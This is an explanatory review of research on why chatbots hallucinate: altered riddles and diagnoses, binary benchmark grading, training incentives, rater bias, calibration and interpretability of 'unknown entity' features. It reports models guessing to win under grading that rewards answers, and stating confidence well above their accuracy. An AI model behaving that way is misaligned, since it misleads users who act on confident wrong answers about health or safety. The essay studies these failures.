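The evidence on 2026 models is less complete. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and 30 altered versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so no trick is needed.

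The models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, they had looked for a trick that wasn't there. The 100 people who took the same test showed the opposite pattern, answering 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones correctly. Average accuracy over both kinds was almost identical, at 67.9% for the models and 65.8% for the people, so again the average doesn't show where the errors fall.

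Every model did worse on the altered riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest, with 91% accuracy across both kinds of riddle, so the failure seems avoidable for a language model. All nine models had extended reasoning turned off. None of these studies tested a 2026 model on altered questions with reasoning on, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains in the mode people would use for a difficult question.

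### Have the models memorised the answers?

A model that has memorised a test will score too well on the original questions, and part of its drop on altered ones will come from losing that advantage. This probably affects the MedQA results. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that the strongest of twelve models could reconstruct about 25% of medical exam questions, including some from MedQA, when shown only the four answer options. Models can infer some questions this way, since four antibiotics suggest an infection, but inference seems unlikely to explain all of them. The models also did much worse on the same exams when the options were missing, although the cases were unchanged.

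Memorising the riddles seems to have inflated the models' scores on the originals and also made them worse at the altered versions. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Memorising a riddle raised the odds of a correct answer to it by 43%, but lowered the odds for its altered version by 24%. If memory had only raised scores on the originals, it should have made no difference to the altered riddles. This is strong evidence but not proof, because famous riddles may also differ from obscure ones in other respects.

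The comparison with people needs some care because the researchers discarded trials in which a participant already knew the riddle. Most of the people therefore had no remembered answer to override, while the models often had one. Someone who had heard the cowboy riddle many times might also say "the horse" before noticing the word "Monday".

The researchers had a model write new patient descriptions from structured records, so the paired diagnoses probably came from a general association between symptoms and diseases rather than from memorised wording.

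### Are the altered questions unclear?

Some errors may come from flawed questions. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote altered puzzles when a model found an unintended answer that was also valid, but some odd puzzles remained. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without wetting its fur, and the answer depends on whether a frozen river or a bald dog is more likely. A wrong answer to that puzzle doesn't reveal much about whether the model missed a detail.

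Ambiguity can't explain most of the failures, though. Fascendini and colleagues accepted any logically valid answer, and people answered four in five of the same altered riddles correctly. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the paired diagnoses and found that 96.1% met every quality requirement.

The doubt is greater for mARC-QA, where physicians missed a third of the questions. DeepSeek-R1 was run repeatedly on the 20 questions, out of 100, that most physicians got wrong. It was consistently right on 45% of them and consistently wrong on 40%. Kim and colleagues argue that flawed questions would have made its answers vary between runs. That may be true of a vague question, but a mistake in the answer key would make a good model look consistently wrong. They inspected the eight questions that both the physicians and DeepSeek-R1 missed, and found no systematic flaw.

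### Is the model correcting what looks like a mistake?

A person who hears the cowboy riddle with "Monday" at the end may think the speaker has misquoted it and answer the intended riddle. A model could also be treating the change as a mistake, which can be sensible. For example, if 1% of people who typed a famous riddle misquoted it and 0.1% altered it on purpose, about 91% of the changed versions would be mistakes, and the original answer would usually be what the user wanted.

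None of these studies tested this explanation directly, and the riddle experiment gave models little room to voice such a suspicion. The prompt asked for "one definitive answer" and a one-sentence explanation, and many of the altered riddles still ended with "How is this possible?", which invites them to look for a trick. Fascendini and colleagues consider the related objection that it is rational to expect a trick in anything worded like a riddle. They reply that, rational or not, the models failed to check whether the content called for a trick.

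Both sides have a point about riddles, but assuming that the user misquoted the question is much harder to excuse in medical advice. A patient who describes an unusual symptom isn't misquoting a famous case, so there is no original question to restore. If a detail does look like a mistake, such as parents consenting when they refuse in the familiar version, the chatbot can ask about it. If it answers the familiar question without saying so, the user has no sign that it ignored part of what they wrote.

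## Why does a chatbot guess when it lacks the knowledge?

The altered riddles and diagnoses contained everything a model needed to answer correctly. For other questions, a model has little relevant information but often answers anyway. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know or asked where the user had seen the letters.

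Pretraining explains where such answers come from, but not why they persist through post-training, when developers could teach the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues blame the way the field grades its models. Another possible cause is that human raters reward confident replies during training.

### Why a guess outscores "I don't know"

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model has a 10% chance of guessing each answer correctly. Under binary grading, it can expect 10 points if it always guesses and 0 if it always abstains. The advantage shrinks on harder questions but never disappears. A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays can expect two or three points.

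Kalai and colleagues prove this for any question with a finite number of possible answers, at least one of which is right. The model may not know which one, but the probabilities it assigns to each answer being right must add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability above zero. Giving that answer scores above zero on average, while abstaining scores zero. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, whatever the model believes. Web search doesn't change this, because a guess still scores higher on average than abstaining when the search fails to settle the question.

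The 10% in the example is realistic. Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA twice, first without mentioning the scoring and then with a note telling it to make its best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

| GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

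In the second run, GPT-5-mini answered nearly all the questions it had abstained from in the first, but only about 9% of those extra answers were right. They still moved it from clearly behind the older o4-mini to slightly ahead, while its wrong answers more than tripled. o4-mini guesses almost every time, and it scored 20.6% in the first run and 20.2% in the second.

Binary grading also gives no credit for partial answers. If the correct answer is a date, "sometime in autumn" scores zero even when it is true. A request for more information also scores zero, though it may be the safest reply to a patient who has left out an important symptom.

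The proof describes the best strategy for getting the highest test score, but it takes further evidence to show that training makes models pursue that goal. The proof also explains guessing better than it explains confidence. A program that checks only the letter in a multiple-choice answer gives the same point to "B" and to "probably B, but ask a doctor". This grading rewards the guess but doesn't penalize the warning, so if a chatbot leaves out the warning, the cause may be something other than the grading.

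### What popular benchmarks reward

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential benchmarks treat abstention and found that nine used binary grading. Eight of the ten came from two public leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' messages from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore still score lower than a reply containing a hallucination.

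The ten benchmarks are a small sample, chosen for their influence. The wider HELM collection includes some tests that reward abstention, such as one on social bias in which the right answer is often that the text doesn't contain enough information. But the ten matter to developers, since Google and OpenAI have both published their models' results on several of them. None of the ten tests emergency advice, so if they lead chatbots to guess in emergencies, it must be by encouraging a general habit of answering.

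Leaderboards have changed somewhat since then. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a public leaderboard called *AA-Omniscience* that ranks models on factual recall and hallucination together. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on it, at 67%, but an overall score of only 43, which suggests that it lost points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also point to the "net score" in Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts a point for each error. But they note that developers often use plain accuracy as the headline result on SimpleQA, as Google did when it launched Gemini 3 in 2025, although the benchmark's creators intended otherwise. Developers can now choose whether to advertise a score that penalizes errors or one that doesn't.

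### How a score could reach a model's behaviour

A benchmark measures a finished model and doesn't change its weights. In OpenAI's web article, Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Their argument therefore depends on benchmarks influencing models indirectly, which could plausibly happen in two ways.

The more direct route is reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model tries answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Suppose the developer's automatic check uses binary grading. A common method has the model attempt the same question many times and compares each attempt's reward with the average. If the model guesses in a share *q* of its attempts, and each guess has a probability *p* of being right, then:

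- the average reward is *qp*
- a guess earns *p*, which is *p*(1 − *q*) above the average
- an abstention earns 0, which is *qp* below the average

Because errors and abstentions receive the same reward, training makes the model guess more often and abstain less often until it always guesses. This can happen without anyone intending it.

By the same formula, the pressure to guess is proportional to *p*, so it is about 36 times weaker for an unknown birthday than for a question with a 10% chance of success. Rewards for correct answers therefore give the model almost no incentive to guess about very obscure facts. If these rewards cause it to guess about an obscure gully, it must have learned to guess on questions where guesses are right fairly often and then carried the habit over to obscure ones. To test this plausible explanation, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same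 questions, give only one of them some credit for abstaining, and compare the copies on dangerous questions that neither saw in training. Kalai and colleagues don't report such a test.

The other route is selection, in which developers try many versions of a model and many training methods, and use benchmark scores to help decide which to keep. Kalai and colleagues argue that this amounts to optimising for the scores, even if no one trains on the benchmarks. To illustrate the problem, they tested a simple safeguard on four leading models in February 2026. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed. The wrong-answer figures below are derived from their published scores.

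| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but accuracy fell for all four models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for each one.

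This is also why Kalai and colleagues doubt that one more hallucination benchmark would solve the problem. They contrast guessing with chatbots' habit of opening replies with "Certainly". A developer can fix that habit with a single test because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests, whereas abstaining lowers scores on almost all of them.

The selection argument is good evidence of an incentive but weaker evidence of what developers do. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, so accuracy can't have been the company's only criterion. Developers also choose their own training rewards and don't have to copy a public leaderboard's scoring. Three of the four people who made the argument worked at OpenAI at the time of the preprint, so they knew from the inside how labs use scores, but they also had some reason to blame the field's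 benchmarks instead of any one company's decisions.

### Guessing begins before post-training

Grading can't be the whole explanation, because models without post-training also guess. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied what models do when they run out of knowledge. One of their prompts began a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. After naming all five, a model can repeat them, produce patterned text that adds no information, or invent more colours.

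Small models mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones gave invented answers. The same shift occurred during the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. After 2 to 4 billion tokens, it mainly repeated facts. Later versions gave more correct answers but also more false ones. False answers became more common partly because the model had become capable of producing them, and they are much harder to spot than a list that repeats one answer.

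The clearest test used questions about people who don't exist, such as a request to list 25 manga by an invented artist, Haru Tanemura. These questions have no right answer, but none of the models abstained. About 15% of the answers from Pythia models with under a billion weights were made up, compared with over 30% for the larger Pythia models.

The prompts themselves make invention more likely, since a base model continues text and a heading that specifies 25 items is likely to be followed by 25 items. Ivgi and colleagues tried removing the number and adding examples of lists that end in an abstention, but the models still invented items. This fits Kalai and colleagues' view that guessing begins in pretraining.

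In most of the models Ivgi and colleagues compared, post-training to follow instructions made the model hallucinate more and repeat itself less. Llama 3 70B was an exception. Its instruction-trained version made fewer factual claims of every kind, because it stopped early or changed the subject. But the share of its claims that were false stayed about the same or rose slightly, so it was not selectively leaving out the false ones.

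### Would better grading be enough?

Some researchers think better grading could reduce hallucination but never end it. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) agree in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that benchmarks reward confident fabrication, but they list this as one of four causes. The others are gaps and errors in the training data, a trade-off between creativity and accuracy, and mathematical limits that they say make hallucination inevitable.

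The main proof starts with a numbered list of all possible models and a numbered list of all possible questions. It then defines the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model on the second, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong, no matter how large it is or how long its developer trained it.

The proof is less damaging to Kalai and colleagues' argument than it looks, because it counts any output that differs from the defined truth as a hallucination. If a model outputs "I don't know", the proof defines the truth as some other answer, so abstaining counts as a failure, as it does in binary grading. The proof shows that no model can answer everything correctly, but it doesn't show that a model must state something false. It also has little to do with questions about chest pain or mountain routes, where the truth doesn't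 depend on what a model says.

Other causes, such as false claims in the training text, are harder to dismiss. A model may be confident in a false claim it has learned, and rewarding it for abstaining will not help if it has no signal that it should abstain.

### Do people reward confident answers?

During post-training, a reward model grades the chatbot's replies. It is trained on human raters' comparisons of pairs of replies. If raters prefer a confident tone, or the reward model scores it higher, the chatbot will learn to drop its warnings. This could explain why chatbots sound confident when they guess, which binary grading does not explain.

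Raters could encourage guessing even if they had no preference for confident replies. Suppose they prefer a reply that looks right to "I don't know", and "I don't know" to a reply that looks wrong. If a guess has a 10% chance of being right and raters miss half of all wrong answers, the guess beats "I don't know" 55% of the time (10% when it is right and 45% when raters miss the error). If raters missed only a fifth of wrong answers, it would win 28% of the time. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that the outcome depends on how well raters can check answers, and checking is hardest on rare subjects.

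There is evidence that people do miss errors. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) asked participants, most of them not experts, to judge whether models' answers were correct. The participants often accepted wrong answers, even on questions that people recognise as difficult. The researchers considered their supervision safe only for easy additions and a range of anagrams, where answers are easy to check and participants missed few errors. Participants in the Oxford medical trial had similar trouble judging a chatbot's suggestions. Professional raters may do better, especially if developers hire doctors to rate medical replies.

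The evidence that raters prefer confidence itself is weaker. Zhou and colleagues state that post-training has usually penalised answers that hedge or look uncertain, and they criticise developers for aiming at models that are "never evasive". However, their participants judged whether answers were correct, not which of two answers they preferred. A direct test would show raters the same answer with and without a warning, then check whether a reward model trained on their choices gives the version with the warning a lower score. The test would need to include both right and wrong answers, because a warning makes a correct answer less useful to the user, and raters may be right to mark it down.

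WildBench instructs its grading model to value helpfulness. Because "I don't know" is seldom helpful, this instruction can create a preference against abstaining, even without any human prejudice. A developer who gave raters similar instructions would get similar results.

### From avoiding questions to answering them wrongly

Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models, from the GPT-3 models of 2020 to GPT-4 and Llama 2 in 2023, on additions, anagrams, geography, science and text-editing tasks. They worded each task in 15 different ways and classified the responses as correct, wrong or avoidant.

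Newer models gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, and they gave wrong answers to many of the questions that earlier models had avoided. GPT-4 avoided almost no questions. Nine pairs of models allowed a cleaner comparison, because both models in each pair had the same pretraining and only one had been post-trained. Overall, the post-trained models avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers.

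The models also did not become reliably more cautious as questions got harder. The geography questions asked for the largest city within a given distance of another, and they became harder as the named city became less well known, which makes them a reasonable stand-in for rare questions. As difficulty rose, the models avoided answering only slightly more often, if at all, and made more errors.

Zhou and colleagues counted any response that wasn't an answer as avoidant, and the early models often produced text unrelated to the question. The drop in avoidance after post-training therefore doesn't mean that models became less honest about their ignorance. A larger share of the remaining avoidant responses stated that the model didn't know, although this pattern was inconsistent. Post-training seems to have turned a lot of useless text into wrong answers and a smaller amount into proper abstentions.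 This change could still harm users, because they might act on a wrong answer but would ignore gibberish.

### What later models have done

Zhou and colleagues tested no reasoning models and none released after 2023, but their central measure is easy to apply to newer models. It is the share of non-correct responses that were wrong answers rather than abstentions. A model that always guesses scores 100%, and one that abstains whenever it would have been wrong scores 0%. The table applies the measure to Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA results without the safeguard or any mention of the scoring.

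| Model | Wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't correct |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 97% |
| Grok 4 | about 92% |
| GPT-5 | about 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25% |

These six models all date from 2025, but they differ greatly in how often they guess. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate and still guessed almost every time it didn't know the answer, while Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions. The drift towards answering everything was therefore not an unavoidable result of making models more capable.

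The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini is surprising, but Kalai and colleagues suggest one reason why a larger model might not be better at assessing its own knowledge. A small model that has no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that has some must estimate whether it has enough to answer. Differences in post-training may also explain the gap, and OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to distinguish between these explanations.

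Scores on the error-sensitive leaderboard have risen quickly. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis's results, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with a score of 33, and the next model had 16. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 44. A model can raise its score by learning more facts or by making fewer bad guesses, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

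## Can a model tell when it does not know?

A model can abstain at the right times only if something about it differs between the questions it will get right and the ones it will get wrong. Researchers have looked for that difference in the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, in its internal activity, and in the confidence it states in words.

These signals can disagree. Suppose a walker asks which of four gullies leads safely off a summit. The model might give one gully a probability of 40% and the others 20% each, and its internal activity might resemble its pattern for places it has no information about. It might still reply, "Take the second gully," and the walker would see only that reply.

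### How researchers measure each signal

Answer probabilities are easiest to read on multiple-choice questions, where the next word is the letter of an answer. Open questions are harder because the same answer can have many wordings, each with its own probability, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by having a model propose an answer, asking it whether the answer is true, and reading the probability it gives to "True".

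Another method, like the safeguard Kalai and colleagues tried on SimpleQA, is to check whether repeated answers agree. As Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) point out in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, this detects inconsistency, so it misses a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

Researchers study a model's internal activity through its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as it processes text. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether an answer will be right. They can also look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to a recognisable idea, and strengthen or weaken one to see whether the answer changes. Both methods require access to the model's inner workings, so most of the evidence comes from small open models or from developers studying their own models.

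A user can get a model's stated confidence just by asking, for example, "How sure are you, from 0 to 100%?" *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025), a review, treats this as the true test of a model's knowledge of itself, because with the other methods an outside observer infers the uncertainty. But the model generates the number like any other text, and training may not have taught it to make the number accurate. Chatbots also don't usually state their confidence unless asked, which can mislead users, as UC Irvine (2025) noted when announcing its researchers' work on the subject.

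### A worked calibration table

To measure calibration, researchers group a model's answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were correct. Here is a hypothetical model's record on 100 questions.

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Confidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 5 points too low |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points too high |
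| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points too high |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group, which is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 11.5 points. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, which here is 83.5% − 74% = 9.5 points. This figure is smaller because the first group's underconfidence cancels some of the overconfidence in the others.

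Good calibration isn't enough for deciding when to abstain. If the model in the table gave every answer 74% confidence, its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't show which 26 answers were wrong. AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. This model scores about 0.59, so its confidence is a poor guide to which answers to withhold.

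### What post-training does to calibration

Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic models with between 800 million and 52 billion weights, mostly before post-training. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Replacing an option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, so the kind of change that lowered models' scores on MedQA can also make their probabilities less reliable. On open questions, the answers that the largest model rated as probably true were correct more often than its answers overall, although models tended to overestimate the probability that their own answers were true.

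The team also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. Models trained to do this on trivia could partly separate the mathematics and programming questions they could answer from those they couldn't, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated there. Two similarly capable models were each somewhat better at predicting their own success than the other's. They had therefore learned something about their own abilities, and not only which questions are hard for everyone.

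OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. OpenAI gave GPT-4 part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and plotted the probability the model assigned to each option against how often that option was correct. The base model's probabilities closely matched how often the options were correct, and post-training made the match significantly worse.

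That result doesn't show that post-training erases the model's information about its own reliability. Kadavath and colleagues saw similar damage in models trained on human feedback, but largely repaired it with a single adjustment that made the probabilities less extreme. In the models tested in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), most of the damage came from training on sample instructions and answers, and later training on human feedback added little. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reports that GPT-4's stated probabilities were much better calibrated than its answer probabilities, so one signal can remain useful after another has worsened.

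Some of the trouble may come from the conversational format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared two versions of Llama 2 and found that the chat version's answers depended more on how a question was phrased than the base model's did.

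### Confidence in newer models

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, ranging from Claude Haiku 3 to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to state their confidence on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on difficult logic questions from a law school entrance test, but mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

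LifeEval, a set of questions, compares a model's stated confidence with the true probability that its answer is right. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability. For the one-year range, the models stated 34.2% on average, but the true figure was 9.6%.

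| Model on LifeEval | Stated confidence | True probability | Calibration error, in points | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 2.5 | 0.09 |
| o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 2.9 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 8.5 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 26.7 | 1.00 |

The slope is the rate at which overconfidence grows as questions get harder. A slope near 0 means confidence falls about as fast as the chance of success, and a slope near 1 means confidence hardly falls at all. Claude Haiku 3, for example, was about equally confident whether its answer had to be right to within one year or 20 years. The five reasoning models had an average calibration error of 3.7 points, compared with 15 for the six chat models, although some of the chat models were also older or much smaller.

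If confidence follows accuracy only loosely, it will be too high wherever accuracy is lowest, so the pattern need not involve anything like pride, as Michael and colleagues note. Rare questions are often hard, so models are likely to be overconfident on them. The reasoning models' good results may not carry over to rare questions, because LifeEval makes the difficulty obvious. One year is clearly a narrower target than 20, whereas an unusual asthma attack can look like an ordinary one.

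Some 2026 models are still badly overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in its answers but was right about 82% of the time. When the relevant evidence was buried, it gave 118 of 123 answers a confidence of at least 90%. Four of the other five were wrong, so its lower confidence ratings were informative, but withholding those five answers would still have left about 22 wrong ones. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated with clean evidence and only mildly overconfident with buried evidence.

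A gap this large between confidence and accuracy matters when mistakes do serious harm. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses nine, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. A model that relied on its stated confidence of 98% would answer, but at 82% accuracy it would lose an average of 0.8 points per answer (0.82 − 9 × 0.18), while abstaining would lose nothing.

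Newer models are not reliably better at judging whether their answers are correct. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 and GPT-5 with standard reasoning 0.117, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than models from the previous Gemini generation. Larger models beat smaller ones of the same generation in every family. Brier scores also improve when a model answers more questions correctly, so part of the larger models' advantage may not come from better judgment of their own answers.

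The strongest models on ConfidenceBench stated 25% confidence, the lowest level it allows, on questions that nobody could know the answer to, even though their guesses were right more often than that. Models can therefore state low confidence when a question is plainly unknowable. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found improvement in the newest commercial models, whose stated confidence was more consistent with their verdicts on whether a text was faithful to its source. However, a verdict can be consistent with the stated confidence and still be wrong.

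The same is true at the edge of what models can do. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and estimate its chance on each. They excluded 13 after an audit and had it attempt the other 87. Its estimates were moderately useful for ranking the conjectures by how likely it was to settle them (AUROC 0.714). That result is perhaps better than it sounds, because every estimate was in the upper half of the scale.

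### Confidence before and after a task

Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a Carnegie Mellon study that tested whether chatbots revise their opinion of their performance after attempting a task, as people often do. Researchers asked people and four chatbots to predict their scores on tasks such as trivia, forecasting American football results and identifying hand-drawn sketches, and to estimate them again afterwards. Both groups tended to be overconfident beforehand, but only the people became more realistic.

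Gemini was the most overconfident. On average, it predicted that it would identify 10.03 of 20 sketches, identified 0.93, and then estimated that it had identified 14.40. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5, about as many as the human participants. Anthropic's Sonnet tended to be less overconfident than the other models.

*Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024) found that results varied by task. In an early part of the work, ChatGPT was well calibrated on football predictions. But neither the chatbots nor the people were very good at telling which of their predictions would be right.

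The team collected its data over two years, and developers have since replaced the models. Oppenheimer, one of the researchers, told Bittel that a chatbot asked for the population of London would search the web and give a correct answer with well-calibrated confidence. The study deliberately used tasks where looking up the answer would not help, and a search would be of similarly little help to a walker asking about an undocumented gully.

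### Features for known and unknown names

There is good evidence that some models register whether they recognise a name before they answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. It classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if the model got them all wrong.

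They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature responded to known names of all four kinds and another to unknown names. The unknown-name feature was active for the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and for "Turquoise Submarine", a song the Beatles never recorded.

On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of the smaller Gemma decline to answer almost every time, and removing the feature made it decline much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

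Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, so pretraining had already produced a signal that post-training could connect to abstention. They also found part of the mechanism. When the model recalls a fact about a person, its later layers normally draw information from the person's name. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made those layers draw less from the name.

The model's answers didn't reliably reflect the signal. When the team asked the smaller Gemma whether it was sure it knew a name it didn't know, it still leaned towards "yes".

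The team also found a feature that helps predict errors in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model. The feature's strength just before an answer separated correct from incorrect responses with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to mentions of undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire that is still under investigation.

### When a name is familiar but the answer is not

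Anthropic's researchers described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. In conversations with users, features that lead the model to reply that it can't answer are active by default. A familiar name activates other features that suppress the default ones, so the model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. An unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, doesn't suppress them, and the model replies that it can't find a record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known names, the model assigned Batkin a seemingly random sport.

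This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact. When the researchers asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, it answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Some of the features for known names were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, Claude declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

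A model can therefore guess confidently about a subject it only partly knows. Recognising the name switches off its default of declining to answer, and it then uses general knowledge of the subject to produce a plausible answer. If the same thing happens with places, a model could guess when asked about an obscure descent from Mount Shasta but would decline to answer about a completely unknown hill. Nobody appears to have tested this hypothesis on mountain routes.

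Even for names, the evidence is limited. The Karpathy example is one case in one model. The researchers had to change the features by large amounts to get clear effects, and activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

A name can also seem familiar because of its form. Helmholtz HZI's *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy* explains that bacterial names follow such a rigid format that even an invented one looks right at a glance. Drug names may pose a similar problem because many share standard endings.

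### Reasoning about problems that have no answer

Information that should lead a model to abstain can also emerge while it is reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five open reasoning models, versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 with 7 to 14 billion weights, on mathematics problems that could not be solved, for example because a necessary number was missing. The prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but the models did so on only 17% to 54% of the problems.

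Sometimes the models made up the missing information and gave an answer. The three models for which the paper gives a breakdown more often kept reasoning until they ran out of space. The smallest Llama-based model invented an answer to 28% of the problems and reached no conclusion on 55%.

To test whether the models had detected the flaw, the team interrupted the models' reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of space, it then correctly abstained. The team also trained probes on the models' activations, and by the end of the reasoning, most probes distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy.

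"Err knowingly" is a stronger claim than these tests support. The team also asked the models to explain why each problem was unanswerable, and the models often could, but asking this reveals that something is wrong. A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Late in the reasoning, the probe may only be detecting that the model has already written that a number is missing. Ferrando and colleagues have stronger evidence that models use such information, because the answers changed when they altered the signal.

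Liu and colleagues' other measurements suggest a milder explanation: the models that failed to abstain may have registered the flaw too weakly to stop looking for a solution. When interrupted earlier, they had answered "I don't know" less often and with lower confidence than the models that went on to abstain.

### Tests on rare, dangerous questions

Nobody appears to have compared all three signals on questions that are both rare and dangerous. The nearest evidence on answer probabilities comes from multiple-choice questions on the US medical licensing exam. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 assigned its answers an average probability of 96%, 93% of them were correct. At a similar probability, only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers were correct. The exam questions had already organized the patient's details, and the right answer was always among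 the options.

The ChatGPT Health study is the closest test of stated confidence. Confidence was hardly higher for correct responses than for wrong ones, although the averages were not specific to emergencies.

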